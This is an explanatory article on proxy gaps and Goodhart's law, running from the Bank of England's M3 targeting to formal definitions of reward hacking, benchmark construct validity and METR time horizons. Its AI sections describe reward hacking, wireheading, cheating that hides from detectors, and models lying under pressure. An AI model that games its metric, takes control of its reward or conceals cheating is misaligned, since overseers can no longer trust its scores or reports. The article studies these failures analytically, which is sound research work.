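# Proxy gaps between AI metrics and the quantities they stand in for

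## Controlling a system through something you can measure

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one they cannot measure, or cannot afford to. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and citation counts for the worth of a scientist's work. Developers and regulators of AI systems rely heavily on proxies because they cannot directly measure the properties they would need to control under theories of AI safety (how capable a system is, whether it is honest, whether people would approve of what it does). The proxy gap is the difference between what a proxy indicates about its target and what is true of the target. Its size depends partly on how people use the measurement. A proxy can track its target well for years while people only observe it, then stop tracking it soon after they start using it to guide decisions.

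This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked on it in 1975. He was thinking of a particular failure in which he had played a part.

### What the Bank of England steered by

The Bank of England's *Monetary management in the United Kingdom* (1970), a lecture the Governor gave that December, listed the aims that every British government since the war had accepted: full employment, growth, relatively stable prices and external balance. It described monetary policy as only one of several ways to pursue them. A central bank can change interest rates quickly, but prices and jobs respond late and also depend on much else. The Bank therefore wanted a statistic that would move when interest rates moved and that had a dependable relation to incomes and prices.

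The stock of money looked suitable. Statisticians measured it in several ways, including M1, or narrow money, which is mostly cash and current accounts, and M3, or broad money, which also includes deposits that earn interest. Goodhart, who had joined the Bank in 1968, and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated demand-for-money functions, equations that predict how much money the public will hold at given levels of income, prices and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the relation had looked quite stable for both kinds of money. The Bank preferred M3, largely because officials could break its movements down into bank lending and other flows of credit that they already followed.

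The Bank's economists later set out the equation in a form that is easy to follow. With a single interest rate for simplicity, and writing *m\** for the money people want to hold, *Y* for real income, *P* for the price level and *r* for the interest rate, it is

$$\ln m^*_t = a_0 + a_1 \ln Y_t + \ln P_t + a_3 \ln(1+r_t).$$

Actual holdings *m* then move part of the way towards desired holdings each quarter:

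$$\ln m_t - \ln m_{t-1} = k\,(\ln m^*_t - \ln m_{t-1}).$$

For M3 the estimate of *k* was about 0.36, so people would complete about 83% of any adjustment within a year. The equation was attractive to a central bank because *a₃* is negative, which means that people hold less money when interest rates rise. Officials could therefore decide what incomes and prices ought to be, work out the money growth consistent with them, and set interest rates to get it. They would not need the direct ceilings on bank lending that had been in force, more or less continuously, since 1939. The Bank used Goodhart's results as one argument for scrapping the ceilings, and scrapped them in September 1971 under a policy named Competition and Credit Control. The large banks gave up their agreement on interest rates at the same time.

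### How the relation failed

Goodhart's equation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. In the two years to September 1973, M3 grew by about 26% a year and M1 by about 10%, according to the Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978). In a Bank study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted the equations to data up to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their predictions with the next ten quarters. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten. In eight of those, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen by chance only about one time in twenty. The M1 equation made errors of that size in only two quarters.

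The main reason is that banks used their new freedom to bid for large "wholesale" deposits, at rates close to those of the money market. A company treasurer deciding whether to hold such a deposit cares much more about how its rate compares with the rates on other assets than about the general level of rates. So when the Bank raised rates generally, deposit rates rose too and M3 did not shrink as the equation implied. At times the banks competed so hard that some borrowers could take out a loan and put the money straight back on deposit at a profit, which added to M3 without financing any spending. By the autumn of 1973 interest rates had reached 13%, and at the end of the year the Bank went back to a direct control, this time on the growth of interest-bearing deposits.

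Goodhart drew a lesson from this in a paper for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The law appeared in a footnote, which he later described as jocular. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives it as saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar law independently, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports that he did so before Goodhart. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

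Taken alone, the British case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The reform that gave the money supply its new importance also deregulated the banks, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of steering by M3 from the effect of deregulation. Hacche considered three explanations (missing variables, badly estimated coefficients, and a structural change in banking) and thought the third particularly applicable. But he also found that M3 became easier to explain once he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, a form of wholesale deposit, so a better equation might have held up for longer. It is also not obvious that M3 lost its connection with the Bank's final aims. Its surge came before the surge in inflation, and most British monetarists concluded that broad money had been the right thing to watch. But the link between M3 and the interest rates and incomes that were supposed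 to determine it plainly failed.

Goodhart also pointed to a wider pattern, which is better evidence. Between 1972 and 1974, money equations failed in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. Britain's M1 fits this pattern, since it was stable while nobody was trying to control it. In his 1978 lecture, the Governor warned that this stability might not last if the authorities tried to control M1 more closely.

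Most people now know the shorter version that OpenAI quotes: once a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". This version omits the footnote's hedge, "tend to", and its word "pressure", which suggests a quantity that can be small or large.

### Target, metric and lever

Manheim and Garrabrant put the idea into notation that works for AI as well as central banking. A system can be in many states *s*. The regulator, whoever is trying to control the system, cares about a goal *G(s)*, a number attached to each state, but has incomplete knowledge of *G* and must act on a different number, *M(s)*. In their simplest model, the regulator sets a threshold *c* and permits only states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. When this kind of control makes the statistical relationship between *G* and *M* collapse, they call it a Goodhart effect, and they distinguish four mechanisms that cause it.

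The target variable, *G*, is the quantity that someone must control, according to a theory. The operational metric, or proxy, *M*, is the quantity that people measure and act on instead. (This *M* is unrelated to the *M* in M1 and M3.) For the Bank, *G* was the state of prices, jobs, growth and external balance, and *M* was the growth of broad money.

Here "control variable" means the quantity someone wants to hold steady, and the "lever" is the thing that moves it. Engineers use "control variable" and similar terms for opposite things. Lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara describe a tank in which two streams of liquid mix. The operator adjusts the inflow of pure ingredient A to keep A's share of the tank at a set level. The share of A is the controlled variable and the inflow is the manipulated variable. Murrill defines the terms the same way in *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory*. In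 the mathematical theory of optimal control, however, "the control" is the lever. Perrier (2025) applies that usage to AI in *Out of Control*, where the control is the update that a training algorithm applies to a model's parameters, and the quantity to keep near a desired value is an output such as a toxicity score. The Governor's 1978 lecture uses "control variable" in a third way, for the monetary aggregate, which is the metric.

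| | Bank of England, 1971–73 | Mixing tank | Chat model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable (*G*) | Prices, jobs, growth, external balance | Share of ingredient A | Human approval of its answers |
| Metric (*M*) | Growth of M3 | Reading on a sensor | Score from a model that predicts approval |
| Lever | Interest rates | Inflow of pure A | Updates to the model's parameters |

Even in a chemical plant, the metric often differs from the target. *Elements of Process Control*, a teaching text, notes that engineers must frequently infer the variable they want to control from what the available instruments can measure. Fitting a sensor does not change how the liquid in a tank behaves, but banks did change their behavior in response to being measured, and an AI system in training can too.

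### Reporting, selecting, training

People put metrics to three main uses, and the pressure on the metric usually grows from one to the next.

Reporting is the least disruptive use of a metric, because the evaluator measures a system and records the number without changing the system. To justify the number, the evaluator needs evidence that the metric and the target go together. This evidence is often a correlation, a figure between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At +1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Quarterly changes in M1 and M3, two measures of the money supply, had a correlation of only +0.1 in Britain between 1970 and 1978. A correlation describes only the data used to calculate it. The range of behaviour those data cover is the reference distribution, and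 reporting measurements within that range does nothing to weaken the relation.

The next case is selection, as when a company tests ten models and buys the one with the best score, or a program generates 64 answers to a question and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Selection doesn't change the candidates, but the winner isn't typical of them. It won partly because it is good and partly because its score happened to overstate how good it is. The more candidates there are, the more extreme the winner is.

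In training, the metric also shapes the candidates themselves. In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do. A chat model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given prompt. Developers want the policy to favour answers that people approve of, but human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. So they collect a limited number and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a large scale. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Each round starts from the policy as changed by the last one, so small changes add up. After many rounds, the policy may regularly produce answers that it would almost never have produced at the start, and nobody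 has checked the reward model on answers of that kind.

Researchers often measure how far a policy has moved by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from where it began. If *P(x)* is the old probability of an answer *x* and *Q(x)* the new one, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over the answers that the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. It is measured in nats, and zero means that nothing has changed. If a filter keeps only the top 1% of answers and leaves their relative odds alone, each surviving answer becomes 100 times more probable, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

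Selection and training can be compared by how far each moves a model's output distribution, measured as KL divergence in nats. Taking the best of *n* samples moves it by ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, provided that no scores tie. That is about 1.4 nats for the best of ten and 3.2 for the best of 64. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so additional samples soon add little. With reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI could typically go to around 10 nats before further optimisation of the proxy began to lower the true objective. Selection alone would need about 60,000 samples per answer to move the distribution that far. The 10-nat turning point dates from the period of GPT-3 and is specific to those reward models and training methods.

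The ordering has exceptions. In OpenAI's work on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked things up on the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. OpenAI also cautions that for small movements, selection produces more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, and two policies that have moved equally far can have very different proxy gaps.

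One measure can also have several uses at once. A laboratory may publish a benchmark score purely as information, but once customers choose by it and engineers tune for it, the score has all three uses. M3 also gained uses over time. It was a series in the Bank's research papers in 1970, a guide to policy from 1971, and the subject of public numerical targets from 1976.

### Three examples

Three pairs of target and metric cover much of the ground in AI.

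When developers train a chat model to be helpful, the target is human approval and the metric is the reward model's score. Scoring a response takes so little compute that developers can do it millions of times, and the training algorithm optimizes the score directly.

When a developer or a government wants to know what a system could do, the target is capability. One metric for it is the length of the tasks the system can complete, which the research organisation METR expresses as the time a skilled person would need. A system that completes half of a set of four-hour programming tasks scores higher on this metric than one that completes half of a set of ten-minute tasks, but these scores don't measure what either system could do outside programming.

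To assess whether a system is honest, meaning that it reports its work truthfully and follows the rules of a task, evaluators measure how often they catch it cheating. Cheating here means raising its score in ways the task forbids or was not meant to allow. The measured rate can fall because the system cheats less or because it hides its cheating better, and the rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

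## What counts as a proxy gap

If a detector catches an AI system cheating on 2% of its tasks and the system actually cheats on 5%, the proxy gap is three percentage points. This gap is easy to calculate because the metric and the target are both rates. A reward model's score and human approval have no common unit, so it isn't clear what subtracting one from the other would mean. Researchers have tried several definitions for such cases, and the same system can have a large gap under one and none under another.

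### Subtracting the target from the metric

The simplest definition of a proxy gap is *M(s)* − *G(s)*, the metric minus the target in each state *s*. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly defines a "reward gap" as the proxy reward for an action minus its true reward. A policy's misalignment is then the average size of this gap over the states and actions the policy visits.

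The numerical difference between a metric and the true value is a poor measure of a proxy gap because it depends on the units. Suppose that cleaning the three rooms of a house is worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and a metric awards 10, 20 and 30. The metric is off by 9, 18 and 27, yet a robot that maximises it will do exactly what its owner wants. Now suppose the rooms are worth 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the metric awards the same numbers with a minus sign. It is never off by more than 0.06 on any room, but a robot that maximises it will clean nothing. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can be far apart and rank all policies identically, or be very close and rank them in opposite ways.

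Like rescaling, potential shaping is a harmless change to a reward. It adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Over a long run the bonuses cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Both groups therefore standardise rewards before measuring the distance between them.

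A proxy gap can be calculated by subtraction once someone has translated the metric into a prediction about the target. Suppose that on the reference distribution, 80% of people approve of answers that a reward model scores 7. If a trained policy later produces answers that also score 7, but only 60% of people approve of them, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap depends on the translation as well as the metric, so people who predict different approval rates from the same score will get different gaps.

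### Comparing rankings

A developer who uses a metric to choose between policies may not care about its units, provided that it puts the policies in the right order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build a definition on this. Write *M(π)* and *G(π)* for the total metric and total target that a policy *π* earns on average. The metric and the target are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies *π* and *π′* with

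$$M(\pi) < M(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad G(\pi) > G(\pi').$$

A metric and its target are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the metric while lowering the target. The metric can still rise while the target stays the same.

Their example is also a cleaning robot. The attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1, but the owner pays the robot only for the attic. This metric is hackable because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. If the owner pays for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no reversal is possible, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Paying equally for rooms of unequal worth can also be safe, as when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the metric fails because cleaning the other two rooms earns more than cleaning the kitchen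 alone, even though it is worth less.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. In the example where the owner forgot only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both the metric and the target. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day averages 0 on the metric and 1 on the target, so the metric ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

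Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a metric and a target can be unhackable only if they order every policy identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The proof is easiest for policies that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose that the pair is unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy must be best on both scales and some policy worst on both. Rescale so that the worst scores 0 and the best scores 1. A policy that follows the best one with probability *λ*, and otherwise the worst, scores *λ* on both scales. If another policy scores 0.6 on the metric and 0.4 on the target, the half-and-half mixture scores 0.5 on both, so it is worse than that policy on the metric and better on the target, which is a reversal. Any policy whose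 two scores differ creates a reversal in the same way, so every policy must score the same on both scales, which makes the two orderings identical.

Policies without a memory need another argument. The value of such a policy is a weighted sum,

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where *R(s,a)* is the true reward for action *a* in state *s*, and *F* is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. The metric has the same form with a different *R*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a geometric picture: unless the metric and the target increase fastest in the same direction, some small change of behaviour raises one and lowers the other. This needs only a little room to vary the policy in every direction, so it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

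For any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that some non-trivial metric is unhackable without ordering the policies exactly as the target does. (The 2026 paper adds a condition missing from their theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.) A company choosing between ten finished models could therefore, in principle, have an imperfect metric that never ranks a worse model above a better one, but a developer who can adjust a policy continuously could not.

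Nearly every real metric is hackable in this sense, so the label does little to separate good metrics from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. It ignores the size of a reversal, and it counts policies that score badly on the metric but very well on the target, which optimisation is unlikely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change in the process. They also caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

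### Counting the loss

Another approach is to ask how much of the target people lose by maximising the metric. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophy paper, distinguishes two such losses. If *s₀* is the present state of the world and *s\** is the feasible state that maximises the proxy, then

$$\text{ideal loss} = \max_s G(s) - G(s^*), \qquad \text{actual loss} = G(s_0) - G(s^*).$$

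Suppose that only happiness *x* and beauty *y* matter, and that true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and resources limit the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness will raise it to about 4.25 and let beauty fall to zero. The ideal loss, measured from the best feasible state, is about 2.4. The actual loss, measured from the starting state, is about 1.75 if the world began with three of each. If it began with two of each, the actual loss is about −0.25, a small gain.

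Reinforcement learning theorists mostly use a measure like the ideal loss, which they call "regret". In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that regret can't distinguish a policy that does some good from one that does harm. Neth's numbers support their objection, since the ideal loss is 2.4 from both starting points.

A loss of zero does not show that a metric is sound. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but puts C above B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, so a test of its behaviour finds nothing wrong. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state. Comparing the reward's ranking with the user's would have exposed the fault before it did any harm.

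### Starting from a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually choose a proxy by picturing some ordinary range of behaviour and looking for a quantity that correlates with their goal there. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, the goal might be short commutes and the proxy might be average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

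Their definition requires a positive correlation *r* between the metric and the target over the states and actions that a base policy visits:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\frac{M-\bar M}{\sigma_M}\cdot\frac{G-\bar G}{\sigma_G}\right] > 0.$$

The bars are averages under the base policy and the *σ*s are standard deviations, so the metric and the target don't need a common unit. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the metric achieves less of the target than the base policy, that is, when *G(π)* < *G(π*<sub>base</sub>*)*. In the simulator, the autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic speeds up, which raises the average speed, but drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

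Laidlaw and colleagues reject definitions that require the metric to stay within a fixed distance of the target everywhere, because in many realistic cases the two differ enormously in a few states. Their definition allows such differences in states that the base policy rarely or never visits. They use it to prove a limit on the damage from a policy that stays close to the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definition by training policies against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies.

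### Hard cases

| Case | Difference *M* − *G* | Ranking | Ideal loss | Laidlaw's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The metric is the target's negative | Large or tiny, depending on units | Hackable | As large as possible | Not a proxy, so no hacking |
| The metric climbs while the target stays level | Grows | Unhackable, since ties are allowed | Positive if the target could have risen | No hacking |
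| The metric is wrong only in states nobody visits | Zero on average, for now | Almost always hackable | Depends on where optimisation leads | A good proxy, until optimisation leads there |
| The base policy is poor | No effect | No effect | No effect | Bad results can escape the label |

Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately excluded the negated target. Maximising it would be disastrous, but it was never a reasonable proxy, and comparing it with the target on ordinary data would show a correlation of −1. Someone who knew this could recover the target exactly by changing the metric's sign, so there is a proxy gap only for people who assume that high scores are good.

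If the target levels off while the metric keeps rising, whether this counts as a proxy gap depends on the purpose. Some writers call this a weak Goodhart effect and reserve "strong" for cases where the target falls. A developer worried about harm can reasonably side with Laidlaw and colleagues, who don't want to count mediocre results as hacking. But for someone who uses the metric to track progress, the gap is real and grows as the metric rises.

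Errors in unvisited states are the hardest for an evaluator to find, because data from current behaviour cannot reveal them. Human drivers rarely stop and stay on an on-ramp, so records of human driving would never have shown that average speed is a poor way to judge that behaviour.

The main weakness of Laidlaw's definition is that the base policy can be poor. If the base policy for the autonomous cars braked at random, a trained policy could block a ramp and still beat it. Marklund and colleagues add that a very good base policy causes the opposite problem, since a policy can fall short of it and still be beneficial. They also note that a single baseline gives no scale for telling a slight shortfall from a severe one. The base policy defines both the range on which the metric must work and the standard of acceptable performance. A policy that wanders through many strange situations would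 cover a wide range but set a terrible standard.

Marklund and colleagues propose instead to compare an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. They add a second reference point, the value of a world whose condition has nothing to do with human preferences. With *V*<sub>0</sub> for the value without the agent and *V*<sub>⊥</sub> for the value of the indifferent world, performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic if

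$$V \le V_0 - \eta\,(V_0 - V_\perp).$$

In the worked example, *V*<sub>0</sub> is about 7.8 and *V*<sub>⊥</sub> is 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 has removed half of what people had. A robot that knocks over a vase does some harm on this scale, but very little. This scale measures harm better than distance from a base policy does, but it doesn't help decide whether a metric was reasonable to begin with.

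### Neighbouring problems

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error. If a student's mark typically varies by five points between sittings of an exam, the average of 25 sittings will vary by about one. But if the exam rewards memorised answers, the average of 25 sittings overstates the student's understanding just as much as a single sitting does. Random error can become a proxy gap when someone selects the highest scorers.

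A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data and does worse on new data of the same kind. This is a difference between two values of the same metric. A reward model that perfectly predicts new human ratings hasn't overfitted, but its score is still a poor guide to correctness if the raters prefer confident answers to correct ones.

Distribution shift is a change in the situations a system encounters. It can happen without any optimisation, for instance when new users arrive, and it doesn't make a metric less accurate if the metric also tracks the target for those users. Distribution shift and proxy gaps often occur together in training, because training itself shifts the distribution. As Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC*, a good result on a fixed test set therefore guarantees little about a learned reward's accuracy after optimisation.

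A proxy gap can exist without reward hacking, which occurs only when a policy exploits the gap. For example, an evaluator who publishes a misleading benchmark score but trains nothing on it has still created a proxy gap.

Surrogation is a mental error in which people forget what a measure stands for and act as though the measure were the thing itself. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the word to describe this error in managers. A manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction, for example, may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. They found that paying managers by a measure makes surrogation worse, though less so when pay depends on several measures of the same strategy. They also found surrogation without such pay, as did later experiments in which managers were only given a measure. Surrogation doesn't require a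 large gap, but it makes any gap harder to find, because someone who thinks the score is satisfaction has no reason to check one against the other.

### The dispute over proxy values

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with living by a proxy. C. Thi Nguyen (2024) calls the replacement of rich values by simplified metrics "value capture", and objects that the metric distorts the values it replaces. Neth agrees that something goes wrong but doubts that distortion fully explains it, because every proxy leaves something out by definition and can still be useful when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth is concerned with when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

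Neth starts from a model by the AI researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which the proxy covers only some of the features that matter and every feature uses up resources. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it omits must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, someone could raise the proxy further by moving resources from an omitted feature to one it covers. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications will eventually put no resources into making them significant.

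But this is harmful only if the omitted features matter enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a condition called Compactness, which roughly means that trading one feature for another indefinitely must eventually exceed the available resources or push true value below any given level. They use it to prove that maximising a proxy can make things arbitrarily bad, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth thinks the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example of happiness and beauty, where a world that starts with two of each ends up slightly better off, since beauty can't fall below zero. It is too strong because it rules out any true value that has a worst possible level, and proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

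Neth offers two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that the best feasible states have more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature, which guarantees that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Under this condition, maximising the proxy is guaranteed to end in a worse state than doing nothing.

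Actual Balance is a more plausible condition than Compactness, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. When maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, Actual Balance implies that the result is worse than today. In the happiness example, it holds for a world that starts with three of each and fails for one that starts with two. To tell whether it holds in a real case, people would need to know how much the unmeasured features matter, and they adopted the proxy because that was hard to find out.

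The result also concerns only the end point, and Neth accepts that a proxy can do good in the short run. One remedy he considers is to optimise until things start getting worse and then stop, which requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, but not how much of it there is. Surrogation would defeat this remedy, because a manager who believes that the survey score is customer satisfaction will take a rising score as improvement even while satisfaction falls.

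### Four ways a gap can arise

None of these definitions explains where a gap comes from. Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by their causes:

- Regressional: picking high scores also picks errors that inflate the score, as when a coach chooses basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relation no longer holds, as when wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it.
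- Causal: acting on the metric fails to move the target, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the metric, as when people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The basketball and umbrella examples come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of problems in the theory of rational agents.

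Several kinds can occur at once. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, while causal effects need an intervention, so the same misunderstanding can produce different kinds depending on whether people select or intervene. Suppose skill at taking tests raises pupils' scores on two exams. A teacher who uses scores on one exam to select pupils likely to do well on the other risks regressional and extremal effects. If the teacher drills test-taking skill instead, the drilling weakens the correlation between the exams, which is a causal effect.

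Adversarial effects work through the same mechanisms as the others but differ in who causes them. The cobra breeders, if the story is true, raised the metric directly without reducing the number of wild snakes, which is also a causal failure. "Adversarial" doesn't imply malice. The British banks whose bidding for deposits inflated M3 wanted profits and did not oppose the Bank of England's aims. That episode was also partly extremal, because deregulation had changed how banks created deposits.

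Wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of the source of its own reward, is even harder to classify. Demski and Garrabrant say it might be an extremal failure, because ordinary actions never come near that option, or a causal one, because interfering with the reward breaks its connection to what people wanted. They leave open whether it is a fifth kind. They also suggest that the kinds tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. No experiments support this rule of thumb, but if it is right, a metric that has held up under weak optimisation has been tested only against the regressional kind.

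## When the target is a theoretical quantity such as capability or honesty

Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms all begin when someone uses a metric to choose or change something. A metric can also mislead people who only read it. This is especially likely when the target is a construct, a theoretical attribute such as capability that people infer from indicators and never observe, because they cannot compare the metric with the target directly.

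### Hidden facts and constructs

Suppose an AI system writes a program that gives the right output on all 20 inputs in an automatic test. The test is a proxy for a hidden fact, namely whether the program also works on the inputs its users care about. The test may mislead, but someone with enough time and money can find out by trying more inputs or paying an engineer to read the code.

A complete record of every program the system has written would not be enough to determine how good it is at programming. We would still have to decide which kinds of programming count, how much weight to give each, and whether to judge the system by its usual results or its best ones. Two people with the same record could therefore disagree about how good the system is without either being wrong about the facts.

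Evaluators can check logs to find out whether a system ran the tests it claims to have run. But how honest the system is depends on what it would do in many situations, most of which nobody has set up, and on whether behaviors such as confident guesses and convenient omissions count as dishonest. A detector that caught every instance of cheating would close the gap between detected and actual cheating, but not the gap between the cheating rate and honesty.

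*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) likens the problem to psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers attributes such as intelligence from answers to test items. AI adds further difficulties. Retraining can change a system between measurements, so a different reading may reflect a change in the system. Competence in one context also may not carry over to another.

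### Evidence that a score measures a construct

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955. A score has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of the construct, meaning the theoretical quantity it is supposed to measure. The evidence has to be indirect, and psychologists look for several kinds.

Content validity concerns whether a test's tasks cover the construct. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked at how benchmarks of economically valuable work obtain their tasks. For one of them, APEX-Agents, investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks. The tasks then went through several rounds of review, some of which used language models to make them harder. Harder tasks separate strong models better, but Epoch could not tell how much less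 representative of actual work the changes had made them.

Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, proposed two further tests with Donald Fiske in 1959. Convergent validity requires different measures of the same construct to agree, and discriminant validity requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of something else. Honesty benchmarks are prone to fail the test of discriminant validity. If a benchmark asks factual questions and counts the true answers, a system that repeats a falsehood it learned in training scores the same as one that knows the truth and lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) separated false beliefs from lies by first asking models neutrally what they believed and then pressing them to say something else. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

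Good measures of the same construct should agree on which model is better, even if they use different standards and so give different scores. The Remote Labor Index and the public version of OpenAI's GDPval both measure performance on paid work, but they rank two Anthropic models in opposite orders. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%. GDPval covers work in 44 occupations. Opus 4.8 leads on its public version, by 84.5% to 78.6%, but Fable 5 leads by 65.3% to 58.9% on a version with held-out tasks by Mercor, which agrees with the Remote Labor Index ranking. This is weak evidence, because it concerns only one pair of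 models, and because Mercor sells expert-made data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of public benchmarks.

The same score can mean different things for different models, in which case the benchmark lacks what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes how this can happen without anyone misbehaving. Some developers train their models on material that resembles the benchmark's tasks and others don't, so equal scores may reflect different amounts of relevant training. The paper's remedy is to give every model the same task-related training before testing it. This largely removed the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones that had used similar computing power.

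Benchmark designers often skip these checks. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in definitions, choice of tasks and scoring that undermine claims based on the results. About half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining them. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

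The remaining kind of evidence is predictive validity, which is whether a score predicts outcomes outside the test. It matters most to people who use capability scores to anticipate risks, and it is central to the debate over AI's best-known capability metric.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because individual benchmarks cover too narrow a range to compare a weak model with a much stronger one. Their 170 tasks ran from picking the shell script out of four files, which takes a person about three seconds, to day-long programming projects.

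First, METR pays people with relevant expertise to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, with human reviewers checking any run that looks like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

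$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* = *h*, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate, in the form that METR (2026) uses:

$$t_p = h\left(\tfrac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

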